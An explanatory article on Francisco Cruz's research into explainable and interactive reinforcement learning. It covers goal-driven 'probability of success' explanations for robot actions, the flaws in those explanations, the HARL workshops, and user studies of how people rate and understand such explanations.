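# Francisco Cruz on explainable and interactive reinforcement learning for human alignment

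## Who is Francisco Cruz, and what does he mean by human-aligned reinforcement learning?

Francisco Cruz is a roboticist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. He works on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Much of his research is on agents that can explain their actions to ordinary users or learn with the help of a trainer's advice. He and his co-authors call their wider aim "human-aligned reinforcement learning", meaning reinforcement learning in which the agent's behaviour fits human interests and social values. He has done nearly all of this work with others, much of it with Richard Dazeley of Deakin University and Peter Vamplew of Federation University, both in Australia.

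Cruz earned a bachelor's degree in engineering (2004) and a master's in computer engineering (2006) at the University of Santiago, Chile. He taught and did research at universities in Santiago until he moved to Germany in 2013, according to the University of Hamburg's page *Dr. Francisco Cruz*. He completed a doctorate at Hamburg in 2017 on interactive reinforcement learning, in which a human or artificial trainer advises the agent while it learns. He was a visiting researcher at Osaka University in 2015 and at the University of Pernambuco, Brazil, in 2018. He worked as a lecturer at Deakin before UNSW announced his appointment in 2022. His UNSW biography lists his starting post there as Lecturer in Cognitive Robotics and mentions no later title. He also led two projects at the Universidad Central de Chile, one on learning from interactive feedback (2019 to 2021) and one on human-like explanations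 by robots (2021 to 2023).

### A robot, six rooms and a table

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, trained a simulated robot on a task small enough to follow by hand. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. It can take either of two routes, each through two other rooms. Each of these four rooms also has an exit from the level. If the robot takes an exit, the attempt ends and it starts again from room 0.

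The robot's *state* is the room it is in. In each state it has three possible *actions*: go through the left door, go through the right door, or stay put. The *reward* is a number the designer attaches to outcomes, here +1 for reaching the room with the table and −1 for leaving the level. The robot has to work out a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, from these numbers alone, without a map or instructions.

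The difficulty is that the reward comes only at the end. A robot that has just walked out of room 0 has received nothing, and so has no direct evidence that it chose a good door. Reinforcement learning handles this with the *Q-value*, the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking an action in a state. The agent keeps one Q-value for every pair of state and action, and corrects it after each step. In the method that Cruz and his colleagues used, called SARSA, the correction is

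Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the state and the action just taken, r is the reward received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. The learning rate α, which they set at 0.3, controls how far each new experience shifts the old estimate. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. They set it at 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for nine tenths as much as an immediate one.

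Suppose all the Q-values start at zero and the robot reaches the table by chance. The Q-value of its last move rises to 0.3, which is 0.3 times the reward of 1, while those of its earlier moves stay at zero. On a second trip along the same route, the Q-value of the move into the last room before the table rises to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.081, because that room already has an action known to be good. With each further trip, the value spreads back towards room 0. If the robot always took the shortest route, the three moves to the table would end up with Q-values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

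The trained robots' values for the first move were lower than 0.81. Averaged over 20 robots, all three actions in room 0 settled at similar values, a little above 0.6. One reason is that the robots kept exploring. They usually chose actions with higher Q-values, but not always, and SARSA estimates the value of the policy the robot actually follows, including its wrong turns.

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) showed members of the public a version of this task. One of the robot's explanations for going right was "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.621". To understand that, a listener would need to know that the table was worth 1 and that each step of delay reduced that value by a tenth. If the designer had made the table worth 100 and the exits −100, the ideal Q-values would have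 been a hundred times larger, but the actions would have ranked in the same order. The answer also leaves out the alternatives. In the same study, the left door had a Q-value of 0.744, so the robot had taken the door it rated lower.

Even the sign of a Q-value can mislead, because the best action can have a negative value. In the slides for his talk *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz (2023) used a small grid world in which the best action from the starting square had a Q-value of −0.181. He called an explanation in such terms "pointless for a non-expert user", and he marked the verbal equivalent, "it maximizes future collected reward", as not acceptable. He and his colleagues want the robot to state its chance of completing the task instead, which was 89.7% for the move to the right.

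### The case for human alignment

The 2020 paper on the robot and the table already listed "human-aligned artificial intelligence" as a keyword. Cruz, Karimpanal and colleagues (2023) explained the phrase most fully in *Human-aligned reinforcement learning for autonomous agents and robots*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Neural Computing and Applications*. Cruz edited the issue with Thommen George Karimpanal, Miguel Solis, Pablo Barros and Richard Dazeley.

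They argue that as learning agents spread into daily life, it is "imperative" that the agents' behaviour fit human interests and social values. Agents without such constraints can do particular damage when they act on physical things, as robots do, or when they gradually come to act with less supervision.

The editors also say that an agent that can draw on human input may learn faster and take better account of its surroundings. This matters more for a robot than for a program playing a video game, because every trial in the real world takes time and energy, and some actions have bad consequences. The robot in the six rooms could leave the level repeatedly because the simulator put it back at the start each time. A physical robot that learned about staircases this way would soon be damaged. The editors add that agents should ideally be able to explain their actions in terms people can interpret,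 perhaps including what would have happened if they had acted differently.

The editors make this case in a single paragraph, and they assert the need for alignment more than they argue for it. They do not say whose interests count when people disagree, or how to measure whether an agent is aligned. The 17 papers they accepted give a better idea of what the term covers in practice. Cruz co-authored three of them, according to UNSW's *Select Publications* list.

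In one of the three, by Millán-Arias and colleagues, an agent learns how close it can come to someone before that person feels uncomfortable. Emuna and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive like a human expert on a highway. Love and colleagues let an agent take advice from several experts while estimating how reliable each one is. Krening used Q-learning to model utilitarian choices by a team of one human and one machine. The paper by Mishra and colleagues is the furthest from the theme, since it involves no human, according to the editors' summary. They showed that a different error measure speeds up learning in the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart.

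So "human-aligned" is a loose label. Respecting someone's personal space concerns that person's interests, while a utilitarian calculation concerns values in a much broader sense. Driving like people also differs from driving as people would wish, since human drivers have bad habits. But most of the papers involve a person close to the agent, as a teacher, a teammate or a bystander.

### The workshops

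The special issue grew out of the first HARL (human-aligned reinforcement learning) Workshop, held on 27 August 2021 as part of the IEEE International Conference on Development and Learning. The workshop's call lists Cruz first among three organisers, with Karimpanal and Solis. The organisers invited contributors to submit longer versions of their work to the journal, whose *Call for papers* lists Cruz as lead guest editor.

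The 2021 call has a more practical tone than the editorial. The organisers complained that reinforcement learning had become much more efficient while most research ignored "human and other contextual factors", which made robots less trustworthy to the people around them. They asked for work on explainability, interactivity, safety and ethics. The topics ranged from learning by imperfect demonstration to fairness, moral uncertainty and safe exploration (avoiding harmful actions while the agent is still learning). They argued that progress in these areas would make reinforcement learning more useful for real robots.

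A second workshop took place in May 2024 at ICRA, a large robotics conference, in Yokohama. Its call, the HARL Workshop's *HARL2024*, again lists Cruz first, now among five organisers, and reuses the earlier text almost word for word. The workshop's programme had five invited speakers, most of whom covered robots that learn from or work beside people, and ten accepted papers. Cruz co-authored one of these papers, led by William Ye, on safe exploration by robots. The workshop doesn't seem to have run again in 2025 or 2026.

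### Two uses of the word "alignment"

In discussions of advanced AI, alignment usually refers to a different worry, that a highly capable system will pursue goals its makers did not intend and that they will be unable to correct it. Cripps, Fischer and colleagues (2023) traced that year's calls for a pause in AI research to the idea that AI might become "so powerful we lose control of it". The HARL calls and the 2023 editorial do not discuss loss of control, deception by an AI system or resistance to being switched off. The closest passage is the editors' remark about agents that gain independence.

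The robot in the six rooms shows how far apart the two concerns can be. Everyone agrees that the robot should reach the table, and Cruz and his colleagues ask whether a person watching can understand how it does so. Researchers who worry about advanced AI ask whether the goal itself is right and whether the system has really adopted it. If a person were standing in one of the doorways, a robot that pushed past them would still collect its +1, because the rewards cover only the table and the exits. It could then truthfully explain that this door gave it the best chance of reaching the table. The behaviour would still be bad, however clear the explanation. But the explanation would have some use, because a listener could learn what the robot was trying to achieve and might notice what the designer had left out.

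The example of the missing person in the doorway also shows where the two fields overlap. A reward is always a proxy for what people want, and an agent that maximises a poor proxy may do harm at any level of capability. The first HARL Workshop included a talk by W. Bradley Knox on "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving". In the special issue, Andres and colleagues found that they had to regulate the rewards of cooperating agents to prevent undesirable behaviour. Harland and colleagues, including Cruz, built an agent that apologises for its mistakes, and used impact minimisation, a technique for limiting an agent's side effects that also appears in the AI safety literature.

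Safe exploration is common ground too. In the same year as the Yokohama meeting, it was on the agenda of the *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop (RLSW) @ RLC 2024* (2024), which researchers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley helped to organise.

Both fields also rely on human feedback. Developers commonly align large AI models using data on which of several outputs people prefer. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025) criticises this practice because the values stay implicit in the preferences, which makes them hard to inspect or control. The advice in Cruz's experiments is usually more direct, since the trainer judges or recommends a particular action, but the agent still learns from what a person happens to approve of. The two fields have also begun to share vocabulary. UNSW's *Select Publications* list includes a 2024 preprint by Harland and others,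 again with Cruz as a co-author, on "adaptive alignment" for pluralistic AI, which is meant to serve people whose values differ.

Cruz appears not to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, regulation, or how soon more capable systems will arrive. Searches in English and Spanish turned up no interview, talk or article in which he discusses these questions. The abstract of his 2020 talk at LACORO, a cognitive robotics school, is about people who must understand a robot to finish a task with it. The slides from 2023 end with plans for better explanations and for robots that learn in more complex real-world settings. His technical papers are not a basis for inferring his views on risk, regulation or timelines.

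## How can a robot explain an action by its chance of success?

A robot that has just gone through a door can explain the move by a feature of its present situation, for instance that the other door leads out of the building. Cruz and colleagues call this a *state-based explanation*. The robot can also give a *goal-driven explanation*, which says how the move helps it reach its goal. In their 2020 paper, the researchers argue that earlier work had mostly produced state-based explanations. Some of that work used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's decision. A saliency map might show that the robot was responding to a doorway, but not how going through it would help the robot reach its goal.

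The goal-driven explanations in the 2020 paper use the *probability of success*, the estimated chance that the robot completes its task after taking a given action. The robot can use this probability to answer "why?" and "why not?", which Cruz and his co-authors consider the most relevant questions for a non-expert. An answer to "why not?" is a *counterfactual explanation*, which compares two actions by their chances of success, for instance 85% against 38%.

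In room 1 of the six-room task, the right door leads towards the table and the left door leads out of the level. In one experiment, the robots had succeeded 86.91% of the time after going right and 4.76% after going left. A listener given these figures knows that left was a bad choice, but not that there is an exit on that side. Cruz and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 user study that a complete explanation needs both goal-driven and state-based parts.

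### Three ways to estimate the chance

The 2020 paper presents three methods. In each, the robot still chooses its actions by their Q-values and uses the probability of success only to explain the choice.

The simplest method is to count. The robot keeps a list of every action it takes during an attempt, together with the state in which it took it. For each pair of state and action it also keeps a running total, Tt, of how often it has taken that action there. If the attempt ends at the table, the robot goes through the list and adds one to a second total, Ts, for each entry. The probability of success is then

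Ps = Ts / Tt

If the robot has left room 0 by the right door 100 times and gone on to reach the table 60 times, it reports a 60% chance of success. Cruz and his co-authors put the memory needed at s × a × l × n, for s states, a actions, and n attempts of average length l. That looks too high, since their published algorithm empties the list of steps at the start of each attempt. Two tables of totals and the list for one attempt should be enough. But counting doesn't work when the state is a camera image, because the robot will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice.

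The next method is to learn the probability in the same way as the Q-values. The robot keeps a second table, of "P-values", and corrects it after each step:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

This is the SARSA rule with two changes. A success flag φ replaces the reward, and is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 1, so it drops out of the formula and delay doesn't lower the P-value. For a robot that always took the shortest route to the table, the P-values of all three moves would approach 1. The extra P-value table has s × a entries, which doubles the memory the robot needs. For a robot that works from camera images, a second neural network would have to replace the P-value table.

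The last method, which the paper calls introspection, needs no extra memory because it converts the Q-value directly. Suppose that the only reward is R, which the robot gets for completing the task, and that it arrives n steps after the present action. The Q-value is then roughly R × γⁿ, so anyone who knows Q, R and γ can work out n. Cruz and his co-authors rescale this distance into a number that they treat as a probability:

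P = (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

Here σ is the chance that a move takes the robot somewhere other than intended. The robot reports any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. The authors chose the ½ and the 1 to make the curve fit the results of the other two methods, rather than deriving them from probability theory.

For the move with a Q-value of 0.621, with R = 1 and no slips, the logarithm is about −0.207. Half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897, which matches the published 89.7%. For the other door, with a Q-value of 0.744, the formula gives 93.6%, but the published figure is 95.8%, which the 2022 study repeats. This error doesn't change which door has the higher estimated chance of success.

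### What the experiments found

Cruz and his co-authors first ran all three methods on the six-room task, with 20 simulated robots and 300 attempts each. After 50 attempts, the counted probabilities for the first move were 48.09% for the left door, 70.46% for the right door and 64.24% for staying put. By the end, all three had converged, and the learned P-values were close to 90%.

They then repeated the task with random slips, so that a move had its intended result only 90% of the time (σ = 0.1). This time the left door had the highest chance of success after 50 attempts, at 68.99%, compared with 51.02% for the right door and 58.65% for staying put. The two routes are mirror images, so neither door is actually better. They attribute the difference to which route the robots explored first. If a robot said "I chose this door because it had the best chance of success", it would be describing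 its own record accurately, but a listener could easily take the statement as a fact about the building.

According to the paper, a robot that is still learning may give a poor explanation that sounds coherent, and people may then trust it without good reason. In critical cases, this could put them in danger.

The authors treated the counted probabilities as the standard and measured how much the other two methods' estimates differed from them. As a control, they also added 20% random noise to the counted probabilities. The table gives the mean squared error for each first move, so lower is better.

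| Method | Left door | Right door | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table, no slips | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
| Converted Q-values, no slips | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
| Noisy control, no slips | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| Learned table, with slips | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| Converted Q-values, with slips | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| Noisy control, with slips | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

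The converted Q-values came closest in every column. The square roots of these errors give a typical gap of 7 to 10 percentage points for the converted values and 10 to 13 for the learned table. In one case, the right door with slips, the learned table had a slightly larger error than the noisy control (0.0171 against 0.0166). The reported correlations between the three methods over the course of training are also high, but they are weaker evidence, because all the estimates rise as the robots improve and would correlate for that reason alone.

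An appendix to the paper covers room 1 in the version with slips, where the methods disagree more. For the move through the left door, which leads out of the level, the robots' estimated chance of success was 4.76% by counting, 14.60% by the learned table and 22.67% by conversion. That move takes the robot out nine times in ten, so the true chance cannot be above 10%. The formula would convert the move's average Q-value, 0.1202, to 48.6%. The published 22.67% may be lower because it is an average of values converted separately for each robot, some of which were zero.

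The second task was to sort six objects by moving them from a central table to one on either side. The authors trained ten agents, each controlling a simulated robot arm from camera images and using a neural network to estimate the Q-values. They used only the conversion method, since counting was not feasible and the learned table would have needed another network. With a total reward of 3 for a perfect run, the estimated chance of success after grabbing an object rose from about 50% to 60% during training. In one example, the robot explains that it grabbed an object because this gave it a 59% chance of sorting everything, compared with 38% for moving left.

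They did not compare these percentages with how often the arm finished the job, and the formula gives some reason to doubt them. An arm that never failed and sorted one object every three steps would have a starting Q-value of about 1.12, which the formula converts to a 79% chance of success. The 2022 study also has a misprint here that matters more than the one for the left door. It pairs a Q-value of 0.237 with a 55.1% chance of success, but the formula gives 44.9%. The printed figure is 100 minus 44.9.

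### Is the converted number a probability?

The conversion starts from an estimate of distance to the goal, so the reported chance of success falls with distance even if the robot never fails. With γ = 0.9 and no slips, each additional step to the goal lowers the reported chance by about 2.3 percentage points. A robot certain to arrive after 44 steps would have a Q-value just under a hundredth of R and would report 0%. If its designer had set γ to 0.99 instead, the same robot on the same route would report 90%.

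The formula can also go wrong when the goal is only one move away. For example, the goal might be behind a door that is unlocked one time in ten, and the attempt ends if the door is locked. Trying the door then has a Q-value of 0.1 and a true chance of success of 10%. The formula gives 50% if σ is 0, and 5% if σ is set to 0.9 to allow for the locked door.

The slip correction lowers the estimated chance of success by the same fraction whether the robot has one move left or twenty, although a longer route gives the robot more chances to slip. The Q-values also reflect the slips already, because the robot learned them while slipping. The authors say they still need to test other values of σ, which may vary from state to state in the real world.

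The formula gives no answer when the Q-value is zero or negative, because such numbers have no logarithm. Such Q-values are common wherever designers use penalties. In the six rooms, an action with an even chance of immediately reaching the table or leaving the level has a Q-value of zero. In the small grid world from Cruz's slides, the best first move had a negative Q-value but a counted success rate of 73.6%. If the robot treated all such values as 0%, it would report no chance of success for a move that had usually worked.

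The converted values matched the counts so well in the six rooms partly because the researchers shaped the formula to fit. The table was also never more than a few steps away, so distance lowered the values only slightly. A third reason is that the counts cover all of training, including the early attempts when the robot was mostly wandering. If a robot fails on 40 of its first 50 attempts and succeeds on the next 50, its count is 60% although it now succeeds every time. Agreement with the count therefore does not show that a number matches the trained robot's real success rate. To find that rate, the researchers could have stopped the learning, run each robot many more times and counted the arrivals.

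The learned table gives more weight to recent experience, so early failures fade from it, and with a discount factor of 1 it has no distance problem. With slips, its values were slightly higher than the counts. Cruz and his colleagues attribute this to the discount factor, which they say makes the agent "more foresighted". But the counts have no discount either, and old failures pull them down, so some of the table's apparent error may come from using the counts as the standard. The table's P-values, like the Q-values, also include exploratory wrong turns, and they can be unreliable for moves the agent seldom tries, as the 14.60% for leaving the level suggests.

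A better formula could not fully fix the conversion, because a Q-value doesn't contain enough information. A Q-value of 0.81 can mean that the robot is certain to arrive after two further steps, or that a single move has a 90.5% chance of reaching the table and a 9.5% chance of reaching the exit (0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81). Any formula that uses only the Q-value must give the same answer in both cases, even though the chance of success is 100% in the first and 90.5% in the second.

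In a related result, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that when several policies are equally good, the Q-values after training are not enough to work out which future states an agent expects when it chooses an action. In their example, the agent chooses between two branches, and each can lead to a reward of 2. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from these values which path the agent expects to follow from there. The six rooms, with their two equal routes, have the same ambiguity. The theorem is about future states rather than chances of success, so it does not directly refute the conversion formula, but the loss of information is of the same kind.

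Yau and colleagues collect the missing information during training. Alongside the Q-values, the agent learns a "belief map", which records how often it expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these expected visits by the rewards and adding up the results gives the exact Q-value if the agent stores both the Q-values and the map in tables that start at zero. In a simulated taxi task, the maps for the two best actions showed two different but equally good routes. They note that this exact match is not guaranteed for neural networks and that the method works best on small problems that are easy to draw. The learned P-table works on the same principle, but keeps one number for each action instead of a whole map.

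### Games, drones and human concepts

Later studies mostly used the conversion method, which needs the fewest computing resources. In *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared it with the learned method in a car-racing game, using a neural network in place of the P-table. The learned method gave higher probabilities, while conversion used slightly less computing power and memory.

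Many tasks have no fixed end, so they have no final reward to serve as R. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) instead used the largest reward available in a single step. They trained nine agents on the arcade game Space Invaders, and all nine learned to shoot down the swarm of alien ships. At the start of the game, the average Q-values of the six possible actions were between 6.85 and 7.15, which the formula converted to chances of success between 67.8% and 68.8%.

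Ayala and colleagues concede that these figures are too close together to be much use in counterfactual explanations. They suggest that any first action in this game can lead to success. It is also unclear what the 68% refers to, since all the agents could do the task. The figures fit R = 30, the value of a ship in the top row, but the game also has a bonus ship worth 200 points. With R = 200, the same agents would have reported about 27%.

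Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) addressed negative Q-values in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*. They trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox in a square 40 metres across, penalising it for moving away from the mailbox or trying to leave the square. In one version the task ended when the drone found the mailbox, and in the other a new mailbox appeared somewhere else. Before applying the formula, they rescaled the Q-values in each state so that the lowest value seen there was near zero and the highest was near R. In the first version, a drone near the bottom-right corner could then explain that it went left because this had a 97% chance of success, compared with 88% for going right.

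The rescaling makes the formula usable, but the resulting percentages no longer reflect the drone's actual ability. The best value seen in a state comes out close to 100%, even when the drone has little chance of succeeding from there. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has failed to learn its task might still report a high chance of success. This is a serious fault in an explanation, because people most need to recognise when a robot is incompetent.

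*EXplainable Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Competitive Scenario* (Opazo, Ayala and colleagues, 2024) extends introspection to competitive play by adding it to two standard algorithms, Deep Q-network and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO adjusts the policy directly and does not usually learn Q-values, so the original formula cannot be applied to it directly.

Lee, Sandoval and Cruz (2025), in *Human Decision-Making Concepts with Goal-Oriented Reasoning for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reward decomposition instead of a single percentage. This method splits the expected reward into parts so that an explanation can show which goal an action serves. Cruz and his co-authors had named it as a next step in 2020. Lee and colleagues combined it with concept activation vectors, which test whether a concept that people choose and define by examples plays a part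 in a neural network's output. They trained agents with different concepts and priorities in a simulated movement-prediction task, and report that their method could tell the agents apart. An explanation of this kind could mention both the goal and the features of the situation that matter to a person, such as the exit behind the left door.

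## Do these explanations help people understand and trust a robot?

People with little knowledge of machine learning find a chance of success far more useful as an explanation than a Q-value. This was the main result of an online study that Cruz, Young, Dazeley and Vamplew published in 2022. They did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the robot or judge when to trust it. Other researchers have since found that people's ratings of an explanation poorly predict what they learn from it.

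### The 2022 user study

Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They expected the survey to take 12 minutes and paid each participant US$2.50. About a fifth finished in less than five minutes. The researchers suspected carelessness and excluded these people's answers, leaving 183 participants.

The survey had four scenarios: a robot crossing a square island, the simulated robot in the six rooms, the arm that sorts objects, and a video of a real Nao (a small humanoid robot) doing the room task. In each scenario, participants saw the situation before and after two different actions. The robot answered a "why?" question about one action (a "standalone explanation", in the study's term) and a "why not?" question about the other (a counterfactual explanation).

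Each answer in the survey explained the robot's action with either a Q-value or a probability of success, chosen at random. When the Nao walked up to the table, for example, some participants read "I moved straight because it has a Q-value of 1", while others read "I moved straight because it has a 100% probability of reaching the table". Participants rated each of the eight answers from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

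Participants also rated their own expertise in machine learning from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the 84 "non-experts" who chose 0, 1 or 2 with the 22 "experts" who chose 8, 9 or 10. Non-experts rated the Q-values 1.94 on average and the probabilities 7.56. Experts rated them 7.33 and 8.36. The table splits these averages by type of question.

| Group and question | Q-value | Probability of success |
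|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, "why?" | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| Non-experts, "why not?" | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| Experts, "why?" | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| Experts, "why not?" | 7.26 | 8.15 |

The published t-tests compare each set of scores with 5, the average the researchers would expect from random answers, rather than comparing the two phrasings with each other. This hardly matters for the non-experts, because their gap of more than five points between the phrasings is much too large to be chance. The experts' gap is only about one point in a group of 22, so it may be chance.

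Non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations and experts preferred standalone ones, but these differences are small compared with the spread of the scores. The two kinds of explanation also concerned different actions. In the six rooms, the standalone explanation was about the first move, which had an 89.7% chance of success. The counterfactual explanation was about the last move, where going straight had a 100% chance and going right had 0%. People who preferred the counterfactual explanation may have done so because its case was clearer. A comparison also helps laypeople somewhat with Q-values, since they can see that 1 is more than −1.

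Counterfactual explanations are still useful because an answer about one action can sound like a justification even when the robot had a better option. In one answer, the robot arm explained that it moved right because doing so had a 55.1% chance of completing the task. Grabbing an object from the same starting position had a 60.8% chance, but a listener would have had to ask "why didn't you grab an object?" to find that out.

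### What the ratings leave open

Q-values were a weak baseline because Cruz and his co-authors already thought them unsuitable for laypeople. The study therefore mostly confirmed that the alternative was better than an explanation they expected to fail. A plain state-based explanation, such as "the left door leads out of the building", would have been a harder test, and the researchers planned to make that comparison later.

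The experts' scores are also a little suspicious. A Q-value means little without the rewards and the discount factor, and the paper reports only that participants received a brief introduction to the robot's goal and possible actions. The experts may have been rating how familiar the answer sounded when they scored it above 7 despite it being so incomplete.

Usefulness ratings also don't measure whether the stated probability is true. If the survey repeated the paper's misprint of 55.1% instead of 44.9%, participants gave a rating well above the midpoint to an explanation with a wrong number, and they had no way of noticing the error.

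The authors acknowledge much of this, noting that participants watched the robots rather than doing the tasks themselves. They also write that "trust should be the ultimate goal of an explanation" and that they had not yet evaluated trust. For future work, they proposed testing what people had understood.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Researchers who test understanding often find it has little to do with how people feel about an explanation. In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Davis Pierson asked 232 people about agents that play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants received a video summary of an agent's play, an explanation built from data about its play, or both, then predicted its next moves, identified risks to it and judged its overall ability. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but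 participants' reported trust did not directly correlate with their performance. A paper from this research appeared in the special issue on human-aligned reinforcement learning, and Cruz and colleagues mention the result in their editorial.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found something similar with the same game. They trained agents to pursue four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible, and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map.

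People did not notice these differences. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 3.56 with the video and 3.50 with the sentence, although their answers with the sentence were barely better than guessing. The reward forecast got the lowest rating, 3.01, despite coming second in accuracy. People who were "very confident" about an answer based on the sentence were right only 20.8% of the time.

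A survey that collected only ratings, as the 2022 study did, would have ranked the sentence well above the forecast. However, the two methods that looked ahead had the highest accuracy, which gives some support to Cruz's argument that an explanation should cover where an action leads. His own explanations would need a different test, because a robot that mentions its chance "of reaching the table" has already revealed its goal.

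Gyevnar and Towers (2025) list several such tests in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers can ask people to predict the agent's next action or to say what would have to change for it to act differently. They can also measure how well a person and an agent do a task together. Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings are useful for finding out what people prefer. In the six rooms, researchers could explain some of the robot's moves and then ask people which door it will take from a room they have not yet seen it leave.

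The evidence on counterfactual explanations is mixed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of 286 people, found benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. Those shortcomings may also apply to Cruz's method, because a probability of success is much like a confidence score. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a task that a group of agents had failed to do, with an explanation of which conditions had not been met. They then predicted the agents' behaviour on a second map better than with an existing method. Such an explanation is more like "there is an exit behind the left door" than a percentage.

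*(when) Are Contrastive Explanations Of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* had less encouraging results. It compared complete descriptions of an agent's policy with contrastive ones, which described how the policy differed from what people expected. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer.

### Trust in the wrong robot

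More trust is only an improvement if the robot deserves it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the whole field, argues that explanations often fail to help people tell good advice from bad. It cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. This evidence is not about robots, but the risk seems at least as great when a robot gives a figure like 89.7%, which looks precise even if the robot has calculated it badly.

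The critique recommends making people stop and ask why the AI might be wrong before they accept its advice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports success with a different approach, showing people demonstrations chosen to highlight how an agent's behaviour has changed. Participants gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then judged whether the feedback had made it better or worse. They tended to assume it had helped. The demonstrations made them better at spotting harmful changes, and their trust matched the agent's performance more closely.

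Some newer studies measure understanding and trust separately. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy, and also rate how much they trust agents they see in game clips. This is better than a single usefulness score, but a high trust rating doesn't show that the trust is deserved unless researchers also compare it with how reliable the agent is.

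### Five kinds of explanation

Cruz and his colleagues do not think one percentage is enough. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) argue for "broad" explainable AI, in which an agent combines several kinds of explanation and adapts them to the listener. They use four levels of explanation that they and others proposed earlier, plus a "meta-explanation" that can accompany any of them. The examples below imagine a more capable version of the robot in the six rooms.

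| Level | What it explains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order (reaction) | How the agent reacted to what it perceived | "I went right because I saw an exit on the left." |
| First-order (disposition) | The agent's current goal or internal state | "I went right because I was heading for the table, not the charger." |
| Second-order (social) | What the agent believed others intended | "I stopped because you seemed about to come through the door." |
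| Nth-order (cultural) | What the agent believed others expected of it | "I let you go first because people here expect robots to give way." |
| Meta-explanation | How the agent produced its explanation | "I worked out the 89.7% from a Q-value and did not count past attempts." |

Dazeley and his co-authors discuss the probability of success among zero-order explanations, although Cruz calls it goal-driven, which might suggest the first-order level. In their view, an agent's explanation of its goal means little if it has only ever had one. The robot would need at least two goals, such as the table and a charger, for a listener to learn anything from hearing which one it was pursuing.

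The paper's Causal XRL Framework (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning) links the levels. It adapts Böhm and Pfister's psychological model of how people explain behaviour, and has seven parts: perception, expectation, disposition, goal, action, event and outcome. Suppose the robot sees a person in the right doorway (perception) and has learned that people expect it to give way (expectation). It puts safety ahead of speed (disposition), decides to go round the person (goal) and takes the left door (action). On the way a wheel slips (event), and it reaches the table late (outcome).

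A good explanation would usually mention only part of this chain, such as "I'm late because someone was in the doorway". Dazeley and colleagues cite an experiment with 124 people in which two kinds of explanation together improved understanding but were very demanding to follow. They therefore propose a conversation in which the agent first checks the assumptions behind a question, such as whether it did arrive late. It then starts with the highest level that applies and moves down a level each time the listener wants to know more.

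With this order, a listener who is content with an early answer can miss the most useful one. In room 1, the most useful fact is that the left door leads out of the level, but this is a zero-order explanation and would come last.

### How much of this exists

In 2021, most work covered only perception, action and outcome. Saliency maps explain what an agent perceived, and Cruz's probabilities explain its actions. A few researchers had begun to explain trade-offs between objectives. Dazeley and his co-authors found no reinforcement learning agent that could explain a change in its disposition, an unexpected event or the expectations of other people, and nobody had built the whole framework.

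Researchers have since added to some of the parts. In the special issue, Rietz and colleagues showed that explanations based on separate rewards are easier to interpret when people also know which subgoal the agent is pursuing. Harland and colleagues' apologising agent explains what it did wrong. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes a system that draws cause-and-effect graphs from a trained agent's games. In a strategy game, the graphs show how the number of one type of unit affects the number of another. Experts in a small study found them useful for inspecting the agent's strategy, but human experts still had to choose which features to include.

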